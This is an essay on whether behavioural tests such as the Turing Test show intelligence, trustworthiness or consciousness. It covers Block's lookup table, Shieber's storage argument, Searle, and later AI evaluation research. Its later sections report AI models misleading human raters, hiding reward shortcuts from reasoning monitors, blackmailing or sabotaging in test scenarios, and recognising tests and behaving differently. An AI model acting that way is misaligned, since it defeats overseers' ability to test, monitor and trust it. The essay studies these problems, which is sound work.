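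Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between weak and strong equivalence, which goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. For example, one program might add up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both give 5,050, and they agree for any other upper limit, but they are only weakly equivalent. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used response times as evidence of strong equivalence. If the limit rises from 100 to a million, the first program has to do ten thousand times as much work, while the second hardly slows down.

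Psychologism does not require an intelligent machine to use the same internal processes as a person. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process rules out intelligence, and he describes a machine that uses it.

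### A table of every conversation

Block began by improving the view he wanted to refute. A program as simple as ELIZA can fool a judge, and a judge may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. He therefore dropped the judge and required only that the replies be sensible. An intelligent being may also pretend to be stupid, so he asked for the capacity to reply sensibly, whether or not the being uses it. His argument against the improved view has three premises:

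- Premise 1: If the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks were enough for intelligence, every possible machine with that capacity would be intelligent.
- Premise 2: A machine that looks up all its replies in a table could have that capacity.
- Premise 3: That machine would not be intelligent.
- Conclusion: The capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Premise 1 only defines "enough". For premise 2, Block points out that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team with a great deal of time could list them and keep those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After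 the interrogator's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. A smaller version stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each possible remark at each point.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team that built it thought of the pun and entered it for that exact point in that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The play is brilliant, but we can't judge the copier's intelligence from it.

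In Block's view, his argument doesn't imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Programmers can give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and its solutions are then its own. He would also call the table unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because its processing would be just as simple. He admits that he can't say much about the richer processing that intelligence needs, but his argument doesn't require him to. We can likewise reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

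### How large the table would be

The table is far too big to build. Block mentions a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a later calculation by McDermott, who put the table at about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries for a conversation of 50 exchanges, or roughly 10⁴⁴⁵ possible remarks each time the judge types. For comparison, McDermott notes that the observable universe has a volume of about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (the Planck length is the scale at which our present theories of space break down).

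Block replies that the table only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible world, including worlds big enough to hold the table. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that passing the test is logically sufficient for intelligence, but it doesn't answer Copeland's point that Turing's principle needs to hold only in the actual world.

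Block also suggested that a smaller vocabulary and programming tricks might shrink the table enough to make it physically possible. McDermott answers that nobody has found a way to shrink it much without solving the hard problems of language and reasoning that the table was meant to avoid.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the table is logically possible, but argues that a judge can rule it out by assuming only a limit on the machine's size. An interactive proof is a method from computer science in which a questioner sets random challenges that someone without the claimed knowledge or ability could not keep meeting. For example, a person might claim that two complicated networks of dots and lines differ in structure, not just in how they are drawn. The questioner secretly picks one of the two at random, redraws it with the dots rearranged and asks which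 it was. A person who can see a structural difference will always answer correctly. If the networks have the same structure, the person can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Shieber treats the judge's remarks as challenges of this kind. Suppose the judge picks k series of remarks at random from all possible series, and the machine replies sensibly to more than 75 per cent of them. If the machine could reply sensibly to at most half of all possible series, the probability of this result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 series and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

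A table needs enormous storage to do as well, because each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possibilities it must cover. A table with N bits of storage can therefore cover only about log₂ N bits of conversation. Shieber estimates that English carries about five bits per word. He generously assumes the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, enough for about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much storage, the table would cover only about 800 words.

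Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for the time a reply needs to travel. Light would take billions of years to bring an answer from the far side of a table as big as the universe. With that restriction, even a table that stored information as densely as he thought conceivable could sustain a conversation for only about 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre could sustain one for 5.6 seconds.

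LLaMa-3.1-405B, which won more than half of its games against people when it had a persona, takes up about 810 gigabytes if each of its 405 billion adjustable numbers occupies two bytes. By the same formula, a lookup table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about nine words, so the model isn't looking up whole conversations.

However, the calculation assumes that the judge may say anything, and most judges in those games made small talk. If every judge asked the same ten questions in the same order, a table with ten entries would be enough. Shieber similarly points out that someone who only reads a transcript, unlike the judge, can't be sure the questions were unrehearsed. A demonstrator may have chosen ones the machine handles well.

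Block had anticipated a limit on storage and argued that anyone who adds one has accepted psychologism, because how much a machine stores is a fact about its inside. He is right about the definition, but Shieber's argument shows that a judge can check this particular fact without opening the machine.

### Other ways to pass

James Moor defended the Turing Test as a source of inductive evidence, which can make a conclusion likely without proving it. As Shieber recounts, Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that the computational procedure a machine was following better explained its success. Moor replied that intelligence explained it at least as well. The two explanations don't obviously compete, since a person's good answers can also be explained in terms of nerve cells.

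Block's example doesn't refute Moor's view, because a table that cannot exist doesn't raise the chance that an unintelligent machine will pass. But other machines that merely simulate intelligence might pass, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious gap in the argument from size. Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument.

He gives a six-line program that passes two Turing Tests at once. It sends what each judge types to the other, so each judge is really talking to a person. Experimenters can prevent this by cutting the machine off from the outside world during the test.

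Block himself proposed a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to work out what the person would type, and another that does the same with the person's nerve cells. Neither needs a table that grows with the conversation, and Block called both "arguably" unintelligent. He later told Shieber that this went too far. A machine that reproduces everything a person's brain does is much harder to dismiss as unintelligent than a lookup table.

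A more realistic program would fall between these extremes. It might have memorised many common exchanges, learnt general methods for some kinds of problem and rely on superficial clues for others. It could be small enough to exist and still do well in an ordinary conversation. We can't use Shieber's calculation to work out how much each of these contributed to its success.

### Whether the table could be intelligent

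Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal process. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that somebody else is whispering to him. On this view, Block's example supports a version of behaviourism.

This doesn't help a judge, because the transcript would look the same if the suitor had composed his lines himself. The judge would need information from outside the conversation to know that someone was whispering them. The comparison is also less convincing if the table came about by accident, because then nobody told the machine what to say.

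McDermott defends the table itself. Suppose cognitive scientists wrote an intelligent program that modelled Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to pass. Programmers often make software faster by writing out repeated steps one after another, or by computing some results in advance. If the conversation had a time limit, they could in principle keep doing this until the program was only a gigantic list of instructions, each giving the reply to one possible series of remarks, which would be equivalent to Block's table. None of the changes would affect what the program said, and McDermott sees no point at which it would stop being intelligent.

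This argument has two problems. First, many small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step makes the difference, as when a man loses his hair. Second, working out the replies in advance seems to require going through the model's reasoning for every possible conversation. If that reasoning is thinking, it happened while the programmers were making the table, and the machine only plays back the results. McDermott himself disqualifies a table compiled from actors' replies because it would only transmit the actors' thoughts, and it's not clear why a table compiled from a model's replies should be different.

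However, his argument makes premise 3 less obvious than it looks. The comparison with a toaster draws attention to the simple lookup mechanism and away from the 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, which contain all the organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that the machine might have some intelligence, because it does process information, however inefficiently.

### Searle's Chinese Room

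The philosopher John Searle raised a different doubt, about understanding, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which mention only the shapes of the characters, and sends out replies that Chinese readers find fluent, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the rulebook as a program would only be following the same rules, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

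Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's. Block objects to one crude process and thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. Searle's rulebook can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, so his argument would apply to every program, including an exact model of a Chinese speaker's mind.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand a word of Chinese. This answer succeeds only if any understanding the rules produce must be his own, which supporters of the systems reply deny. McDermott likewise objects to picking one part of a computer, imagining a person in its place and attributing that person's ignorance to the whole machine.

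Whoever is right, the room gives its correspondents no practical reason to worry. Searle stipulates that the replies are good, and nothing in his argument predicts that they will get worse. (Whether the room could have experiences is a separate question.)

### When a hidden process has consequences

McDermott points out that Block's table, by contrast, can pass only if the conversation has a fixed time limit and the judges don't compare notes before deciding. A judge who kept typing past the limit would get no reply. In the version that stores one reply at each point, two judges who typed the same remarks would get identical answers. So the process has visible effects, but the rules of the test happen to keep judges from seeing them.

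Consider two programs that add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. One uses the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying if necessary and then adding the tens. The other looks up the answer in a table of 10,000 sums. They give the same answer for every pair in that range, but they respond differently to other changes:

| Change | Schoolbook method | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for 100 + 7 | Gives 107 | Has no entry |
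| A small part fails | Losing the carry from the ones spoils 4,500 sums | Losing one entry spoils one sum |
| The user wants sums in base eight | Needs a new rule for when to carry | Needs thousands of new entries |

The schoolbook method handles new inputs better and is easier to adapt, but a small fault does less damage to the table. What happens after the test determines whether the difference in process matters and which program is better.

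Trained systems can also agree on a test and disagree on something new. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same training data and differed only in random details of the training. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. The researchers also tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. A copy that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other will get such pairs wrong, but can still do well on the standard test, where that clue often works.

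Networks with identical outputs can also respond very differently to changes in their internal connections. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that draw a picture by working out the colour of each point from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and software bred variations of them. One of these networks draws a skull, and the researchers used ordinary training to make another network of the same design draw the same skull.

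The two pictures are practically identical, but the networks produce them in different ways. The Picbreeder network has separate parts for recognisable features, and it represents the two sides of the face as mirror images. Changing a single connection can open or close the skull's mouth, and changing another can make an eye wink. In the conventionally trained network, the information is scattered and mixed up, and similar changes tend to distort the whole picture. Someone who wants only this picture can use either network, but an artist who wants to make the skull wink would do better with the one from Picbreeder.

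Further training also works by changing connections, so Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models organised like the conventionally trained network will be worse at learning new things and at handling unfamiliar cases. Their direct evidence comes from a few small networks, each of which had to draw only one picture. Training on a vast range of text favours reusable parts more than drawing one picture does, so a large language model may be better organised than these networks.

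### How a model adds 36 and 59

Asking a system how it got its answer does not always reveal the process it used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describe an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more readable copy of its workings out of "features", units that respond to recognisable things such as a number ending in 6. They traced how the features affected one another, and tested such accounts of the model's process by altering features inside the model to see whether its output changed as expected.

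When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at the same time. One estimates the total at roughly 92. The other combines the 6 and the 9 to find that the total ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a close enough estimate and the last digit together give 95. But when asked how it did the sum, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

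The model described a correct way to add the numbers, but it added them differently. According to the researchers, the model learnt to describe addition from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing it. People also misreport their own thinking. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, then said they had chosen it for its quality.

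The path that finds the last digit looks like a small lookup table, but the model also uses the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 outside explicit sums. For example, the feature helps it predict the year in a journal citation, where the year equals the volume number plus a starting year. A memorised fact can be part of a flexible method, just as a child who has learnt by heart that 6 and 9 make 15 can use that fact in any sum.

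The false description does no harm to someone who needs only the answer 95, or to a pupil learning to add, since the method it describes works. It would matter to someone who used it to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 and can make the same mistake in any sum that needs a carry. A model whose estimate is too low could also answer 85, but its mistakes should depend on how hard the total is to estimate. A single wrong answer would not show which method had failed, and the model's explanation would lead a reader to the wrong one.

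### The reply that only behaviour matters

Defenders of behavioural tests can point out that all these consequences are behaviour, since the BERT copies gave different answers to new questions and the networks drew different pictures after a change. On this view, a process matters only through its effects on behaviour in some situation. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who would credit a robot with knowing a language if it behaved like a speaker in the essential ways, even if its mechanism were entirely different from ours.

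For practical purposes, this seems right. Someone who wants correct sums has no reason to care how a machine produces them, as long as it gets them right in all the conditions the work will involve. Psychologism is no reason for that person to reject the machine, because Block's two systems never differ in what they do. Whether one of them is truly intelligent may still matter for other reasons.

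However, "behaviour somewhere" includes answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, and what happens after a fault or an update. That is close to the pragmatists' broad standard, so the reply does not support premise 2 of the indistinguishability rule, which concerns one judge and one test.

Knowing the process can make a short test much more informative. There are 10²⁰ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, counting those that start with zeros, and a machine that checked a billion sums per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Engineers can test a pocket calculator with far fewer sums because they know that its circuit handles each column of digits by the same rule and passes on any carry, so they can check the rule and the connections instead. Without that knowledge, a million correct answers would leave nearly all the sums untested.

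Nobody understands a large language model to this degree. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the model's processing. People who use such a model have to rely mostly on its behaviour, so they have good reason to use it on tasks close to those they have tested. A shop that only needs to add pairs of whole-pound prices below £100 could check all 10,000 sums and ignore how its till works, at least until somebody changes the software.

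## Systems trained or built to pass the test

Most tests cover only a small part of what a system will do, so it matters whether the system's makers were aiming at the test. But if a shop checks all 10,000 sums its till can do, it doesn't need to ask whether the manufacturer knew about the check.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written on the risks of AI, argued that passing the Turing Test is weaker evidence of intelligence if a machine was designed to pass it. He imagined that nobody had heard of the test and that an engineer had built a machine to track rats across a city. If that machine could also converse as well as a person, this would be strong evidence of intelligence, because nobody had designed it to converse. In reality nearly everyone in AI has heard of the test, so Armstrong expected the first machines that passed to be ones designed to pass. His objection is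 a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

### The same pass from two machines

Bayes's rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose someone gives each of two machines a 10 per cent chance of being intelligent, and then both pass the same test:

| | Rat tracker | Machine built to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if intelligent | 50% | 90% |
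| Chance of passing if not intelligent | 0.1% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio (first row ÷ second) | 500 | 1.2 |
| Probability of intelligence after a pass | 98% | 12% |

The figures are invented, but the second row shows the main difference between the two machines. An unintelligent rat tracker would almost never talk like a person by accident, while an unintelligent chatbot might well do so if its makers had spent years learning what fools judges.

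Makers can raise a chatbot's chance of passing the test without understanding why it works. If they try out 100 chatbots, each with a 2 per cent chance of fooling a practice panel, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and they can enter that one in the real test. Whether it passes depends on why it fooled the practice panel. If the panel was careless that day, new judges will probably catch the chatbot. If it succeeded by making spelling mistakes, and people in general take those as a sign of a human author, it will fool the new judges too.

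Working to pass a test can also produce the ability it is meant to measure. Someone who practises for a typing test becomes a faster typist. Some of Armstrong's readers argued that the same applies to conversation, because a judge may ask about anything and they could not see how a machine would keep up without real intelligence. Armstrong agreed that it was a matter of degree and that longer, more complicated tests would be better evidence. A harder test would lower the 75 per cent figure in the table.

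He also thought it plausible that a machine could talk almost perfectly and be good at nothing else, producing plans that sounded sensible and failed. Language models have turned out to be much more useful than that. GPT-4.5, which judges took for the human more often than real people, was a general-purpose model, and such models also write working software. But GPT-4.5 was no rat tracker either. It had learned by predicting human writing, which is close to practising for a typed conversation, and it needed a persona to win. Its success therefore counts for more than a purpose-built chatbot's and for less than a rat tracker's. (The same reasoning affects how much a machine's talk about its feelings can show.)

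### Training on approval

Developers often train language models by having people compare a model's replies, then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. These people can reward only what looks right to them. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, compares the model to a student who learns to write what a professor with strong and sometimes mistaken opinions wants to hear.

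On easy questions, the best way for a model to look right is usually to be right, but on hard ones it can also win approval by making its wrong answers more persuasive. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. Its judges approve 36 of the right answers and only 3 of the 60 wrong ones, which are clumsy. Training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, and the judges approve 18 of them, along with the same 36 right ones. Total approvals have risen from 39 to 54, but the model is right no more often than before, and the chance that an approved answer is right has fallen from 92 to 67 per cent.

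In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models on reading questions and programming problems. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing people, but not better at the tasks. People who had only a few minutes to check an answer became more likely to approve a wrong one. Those models are old now, and a judge with more time or better tools would have approved fewer wrong answers.

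Later work has looked at whether a model's explanations reveal that it is answering to please its judge. Siegel and Turpin describe experiments in which researchers put hints in prompts, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and rewarded the model for answering A even when A was wrong. Models learned to choose A and to give plausible reasons for it, usually without mentioning the professor. Models first trained to acknowledge such hints still learned to exploit them, but their explanations almost always disclosed this.

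### Training on the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. This helps only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that also acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model's training. Google analysed it to see how this affected shortcuts, which are ways for a model to earn reward without doing the task as intended.

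During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

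In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, probably caused the silence about shortcuts in the other run.

### Training on the test itself

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on cases like those in a test with one trained on something quite different. It uses three tests that offer a model a tempting way to misbehave. In one, the model acts as an assistant with access to a company's emails, which show that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. This gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. The other two tests offer a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

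The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1 per cent. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These looked much less like the tests, since the assistant was not tempted itself, but they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

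Training on scenarios like the tests and training on advice led to equally good test scores. But in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct, the first method did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They still consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's rules, where fixing the tested cases solves most of the problem.

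This example applies Armstrong's argument to real systems. The advice-trained model resembles the rat tracker because its low score on the temptation tests came from training for something else. Anyone comparing the two scores would need to know how the researchers trained each model, which the scores don't show. Kutasov and colleagues say the audit cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations that none of their tests cover.

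### Good behaviour with two explanations

A system that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when observed can produce identical test results. Suppose that before testing, a company thinks its new system is probably sound but sees two ways in which it could be bad:

| Kind of system | Probability before | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 80% | 95% | 93.3% |
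| Behaves badly everywhere | 15% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Behaves well only in tests | 5% | 95% | 5.8% |

Passing the test nearly ruled out an openly bad system, which made it useful. But a system that behaves well everywhere is still 16 times as likely as one that behaves well only in tests, just as it was before the test. A hundred more tests of the same kind would not change that ratio.

A system of the last kind might have learned to behave well in scenarios that were all alike, without learning to do so elsewhere. The result could be just as bad for the company as if the system were scheming.

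### Whether a perfect imitation of people would be safe

Some people have argued that being indistinguishable from a person would be enough for a machine to be trusted. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) describes the idea that a machine that behaves indistinguishably from a person also behaves indistinguishably in moral matters, because moral behaviour is part of behaviour. That idea leads to a Moral Turing Test.

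*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a proof of the claim in its title. It assumes that for any person there could be a machine copy that passes a very strong test. The judge may be any combination of people and machines that uses up to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and may compare many copies of the person with many copies of the machine, over about a year and in different moods. The post calls an AI "aligned" if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as continued human government.

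Suppose everyone in the world is replaced with a copy, one at a time, starting with people such as the US president. If a replacement detectably changed what happened in the world, the rest of the world would count as a judge that had told the copy from the person. The assumption rules that out, so the outcomes must stay the same.

This resembles the hybrid proofs used in cryptography and has the same weakness, since differences too small to detect at one step could add up over eight billion steps. The limit on the judge is also a problem. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very rough estimate, the world's population would use up 10³⁰ operations in about a day and a half, so the test could miss changes that took longer to appear. The post suggests limiting the judge to each person's immediate surroundings, but concedes that this makes the proof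 less clean.

Most of the commenters' objections were that a clever machine might realise it was being tested, do what the testers wanted and pursue its own aims later. The author answered that such a machine would have failed, since the person would not have behaved that way. On this view, passing the strong test is a mathematical property that a machine either has or lacks, whether or not anyone can measure it, just as a building has a centre of mass even if nobody can measure it.

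One critic replied that a test is "something you do before it matters". Suppose a bank tests applicants for trustworthiness and hires someone who passes, then steals all its money. Saying afterwards that the thief really failed the test doesn't help the bank. The critic added that the test would be almost worthless if the bank had also advertised on a forum for con artists who were brilliant actors. The bank would do better to avoid attracting them.

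The proof is roughly right about perfect copies, apart from the gaps above. But we can't use it to determine whether a particular machine is such a copy, because that would require knowing how the machine behaves in every possible situation. The author also suggested choosing the smallest model that reproduces the person's behaviour, to leave no room for anything hidden. That would be a real reason for trust if training worked that way. However, a model might need very little extra machinery to behave differently in tests, and how much it needs depends on how models work inside.

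Even a perfect copy would inherit human faults. Other commenters pointed to dictatorship, corruption and wars of aggression, which have all happened without AI. The post claims only that outcomes would be as good as those people would have achieved.

### Models that recognise tests

The commenters assume that a machine can tell when it is being tested, and current models sometimes can. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, told its testers that it was in a test about 13 per cent of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios resembling the company's blackmail test, which may have contributed. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that the rate had risen from 1 or 2 per cent in an earlier Claude model to about 20 per cent in some experimental ones.

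Developers' own assessments from 2026 also found that models recognise tests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did so at significant rates and did not always mention it. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it much more often than earlier models had, Anthropic found. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also recognised tests much more often than its predecessors, but in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds mixed evidence on how much this affected its results.

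It isn't always clear whether a model has recognised an evaluation or a training environment. OpenAI published examples in which a model speculated in detail about how its answer would be scored, but referred to both. A model that tailors its answers to the grader may not distinguish the two.

Models often behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert misconduct increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. But *models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post from Google DeepMind, describes Gemini models that took unethical actions after reasoning that the scenario was simulated or fictional, much as a person might shoot someone in a computer game. A developer who assumed that models always behave better when they recognise a test would therefore sometimes overestimate the danger from bad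 results.

### Tests that look like real use

Defenders of behavioural tests can reasonably reply that if a system cannot tell tests from real use, it cannot save its good behaviour for the tests. Its conduct in tests is then good evidence of its conduct elsewhere. This reply uses the indistinguishability rule, with the machine as the judge and tests and real use as the two things it cannot tell apart.

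Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of test conversations and 6 per cent of real ones. Given equal numbers of each, a judge who answered "real" whenever the model misbehaved and "test" otherwise would be right 52.5 per cent of the time, which is 50 per cent plus half the gap between the two rates. If no judge with the model's abilities could be right more than 51 per cent of the time, misbehaviour could be at most 2 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. Unlike the ordinary Turing Test, this argument doesn't assume that unseen differences are unimportant, because a model can't respond to a difference it can't detect.

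Making the advantage small enough is difficult. A gap of 2 percentage points is tolerable for bad jokes but not for sabotage. To guarantee that the probability of a disaster was at most 1 in 10,000 higher in use than in testing, testers would have to keep such a judge's accuracy below 50.005 per cent. They would also have to measure how well the model can tell testing from use, and its stated guesses give only a minimum for that ability.

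Testers can still build much more realistic tests than an invented company whose inbox contains implausibly many scandals. *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* describes tests that set models coding tasks in software from real internal research projects. The tasks themselves, such as reviewing changes to a monitor, gave models a chance to tamper with safeguards, which an honest model would have no reason to do. The researchers therefore didn't need to plant a weakness for the model to find.

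Armstrong recommended varied tests that designers had not seen. Google DeepMind (2026) announced an arrangement for outside testers to examine one of its smaller Gemini models with confidential questions, inside a cryptographically protected environment, so that developers can't use the questions, knowingly or not, to prepare later models. Secrecy doesn't make the questions realistic, however, and a model could still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test question.

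Unannounced tests scattered through months of ordinary work come closer to real use, much as a restaurant inspector who books under another name sees a more typical dinner. A developer can go further and monitor real use itself, which leaves no difference to detect. But as with the bank, the evidence may arrive after the money has gone. Some situations are also hard to stage convincingly, since nobody will give a model real control over a power station, for example, just to test it.

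### What evidence from inside adds

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. The blog monkfrom.earth describes a tool that Anthropic published in May 2026. One part turns Claude's internal state into English, another tries to rebuild the state from the English, and training improves both until the rebuilt state matches the original. The tool indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Claude's written reasoning rarely showed that it had recognised a test.

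A judge who answered "test" whenever this internal sign appeared would be right about 62 per cent of the time, which is far too often for the defenders' reply to guarantee much here. Part of the difference may come from comparing programming with ordinary conversation. Testers can also compare Claude's conduct on the problems where the sign appeared with its conduct on the rest, which they could not have done from its written reasoning alone.

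According to Transformer, Anthropic's researchers found internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that responded to fake or suspicious material, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test mainly reminded the model of its principles, and saw no sign of intent to deceive.

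An ordinary test could not have separated those explanations, because it shows only how the model behaves when nobody has altered what it recognises. But the internal experiment also depended on behavioural tests, since researchers had to rerun the blackmail scenario to see what suppressing the features had changed. They also had to assume that they had found the right features and hadn't disturbed anything else. For now, a developer has better grounds for trusting a model if it behaves well in realistic tests and still does so when researchers suppress its recognition that they are tests.

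Internal evidence can also lose its value the same way the written reasoning did in Google's training run. Thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training models directly against its monitors, to keep the models' reasoning informative. Hobbhahn sees the same danger in trying to train recognition away, because rewarding a model for showing no signs of recognition might remove only the signs.

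## Experience, moral status and origin

A developer who doubts that a model will behave well can keep watching it, but watching may never settle whether the model feels anything. A letter written by a program can also be identical to one written by a friend. People may have good reason to care whether a model has feelings and who wrote a letter, even if no conversation could reveal either.

### The polite convention

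In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that another person thinks, since the only way to be certain would be to be that person. He wrote that instead of arguing endlessly about this, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than doubt that other people think.

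Philosophers call this difficulty the other-minds problem, and Turing's reply is an argument from parity:

- Premise 1: Our evidence that other people have minds is the way they behave.
- Premise 2: A machine could behave in the same way.
- Conclusion: If it did, we should either credit it with a mind or doubt that other people have minds.

Turing was defending a test for thinking. He granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

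Li (2025), in *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*, applies the argument to consciousness. Li imagines a "perfect mimic", a machine that no one could tell from a human being by observation or interaction. Anyone who denies that it is conscious must appeal to something other than its behaviour, such as its private feelings, its material or its origin. But we don't check any of these before believing that a friend is in pain. Li concludes that the sceptic must either doubt everyone else's consciousness or reason inconsistently. Li claims only that we would have the same grounds for believing the mimic is conscious as we have with people, not that it would actually be conscious.

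Premise 1 is the weak point. Each of us directly knows one conscious being, ourselves, and other people resemble us in much more than behaviour. They have the same kind of brain, grew up from infancy and share our ancestors. We don't have to confirm this for each new acquaintance, just as a shopper can expect a yolk in every egg without cracking them all first. But the shopper would reconsider on learning that one of the eggs came from a toy factory.

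Li treats a machine's origin and material as inaccessible, like its private feelings. But anyone can find out that a robot came off an assembly line, and once we know this, we lack some of the evidence for its feelings that we have for other people's. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, makes the same point about dogs. When a dog yelps, its nervous system and the ancestry it shares with us are further evidence that it feels pain, and a robot dog has neither.

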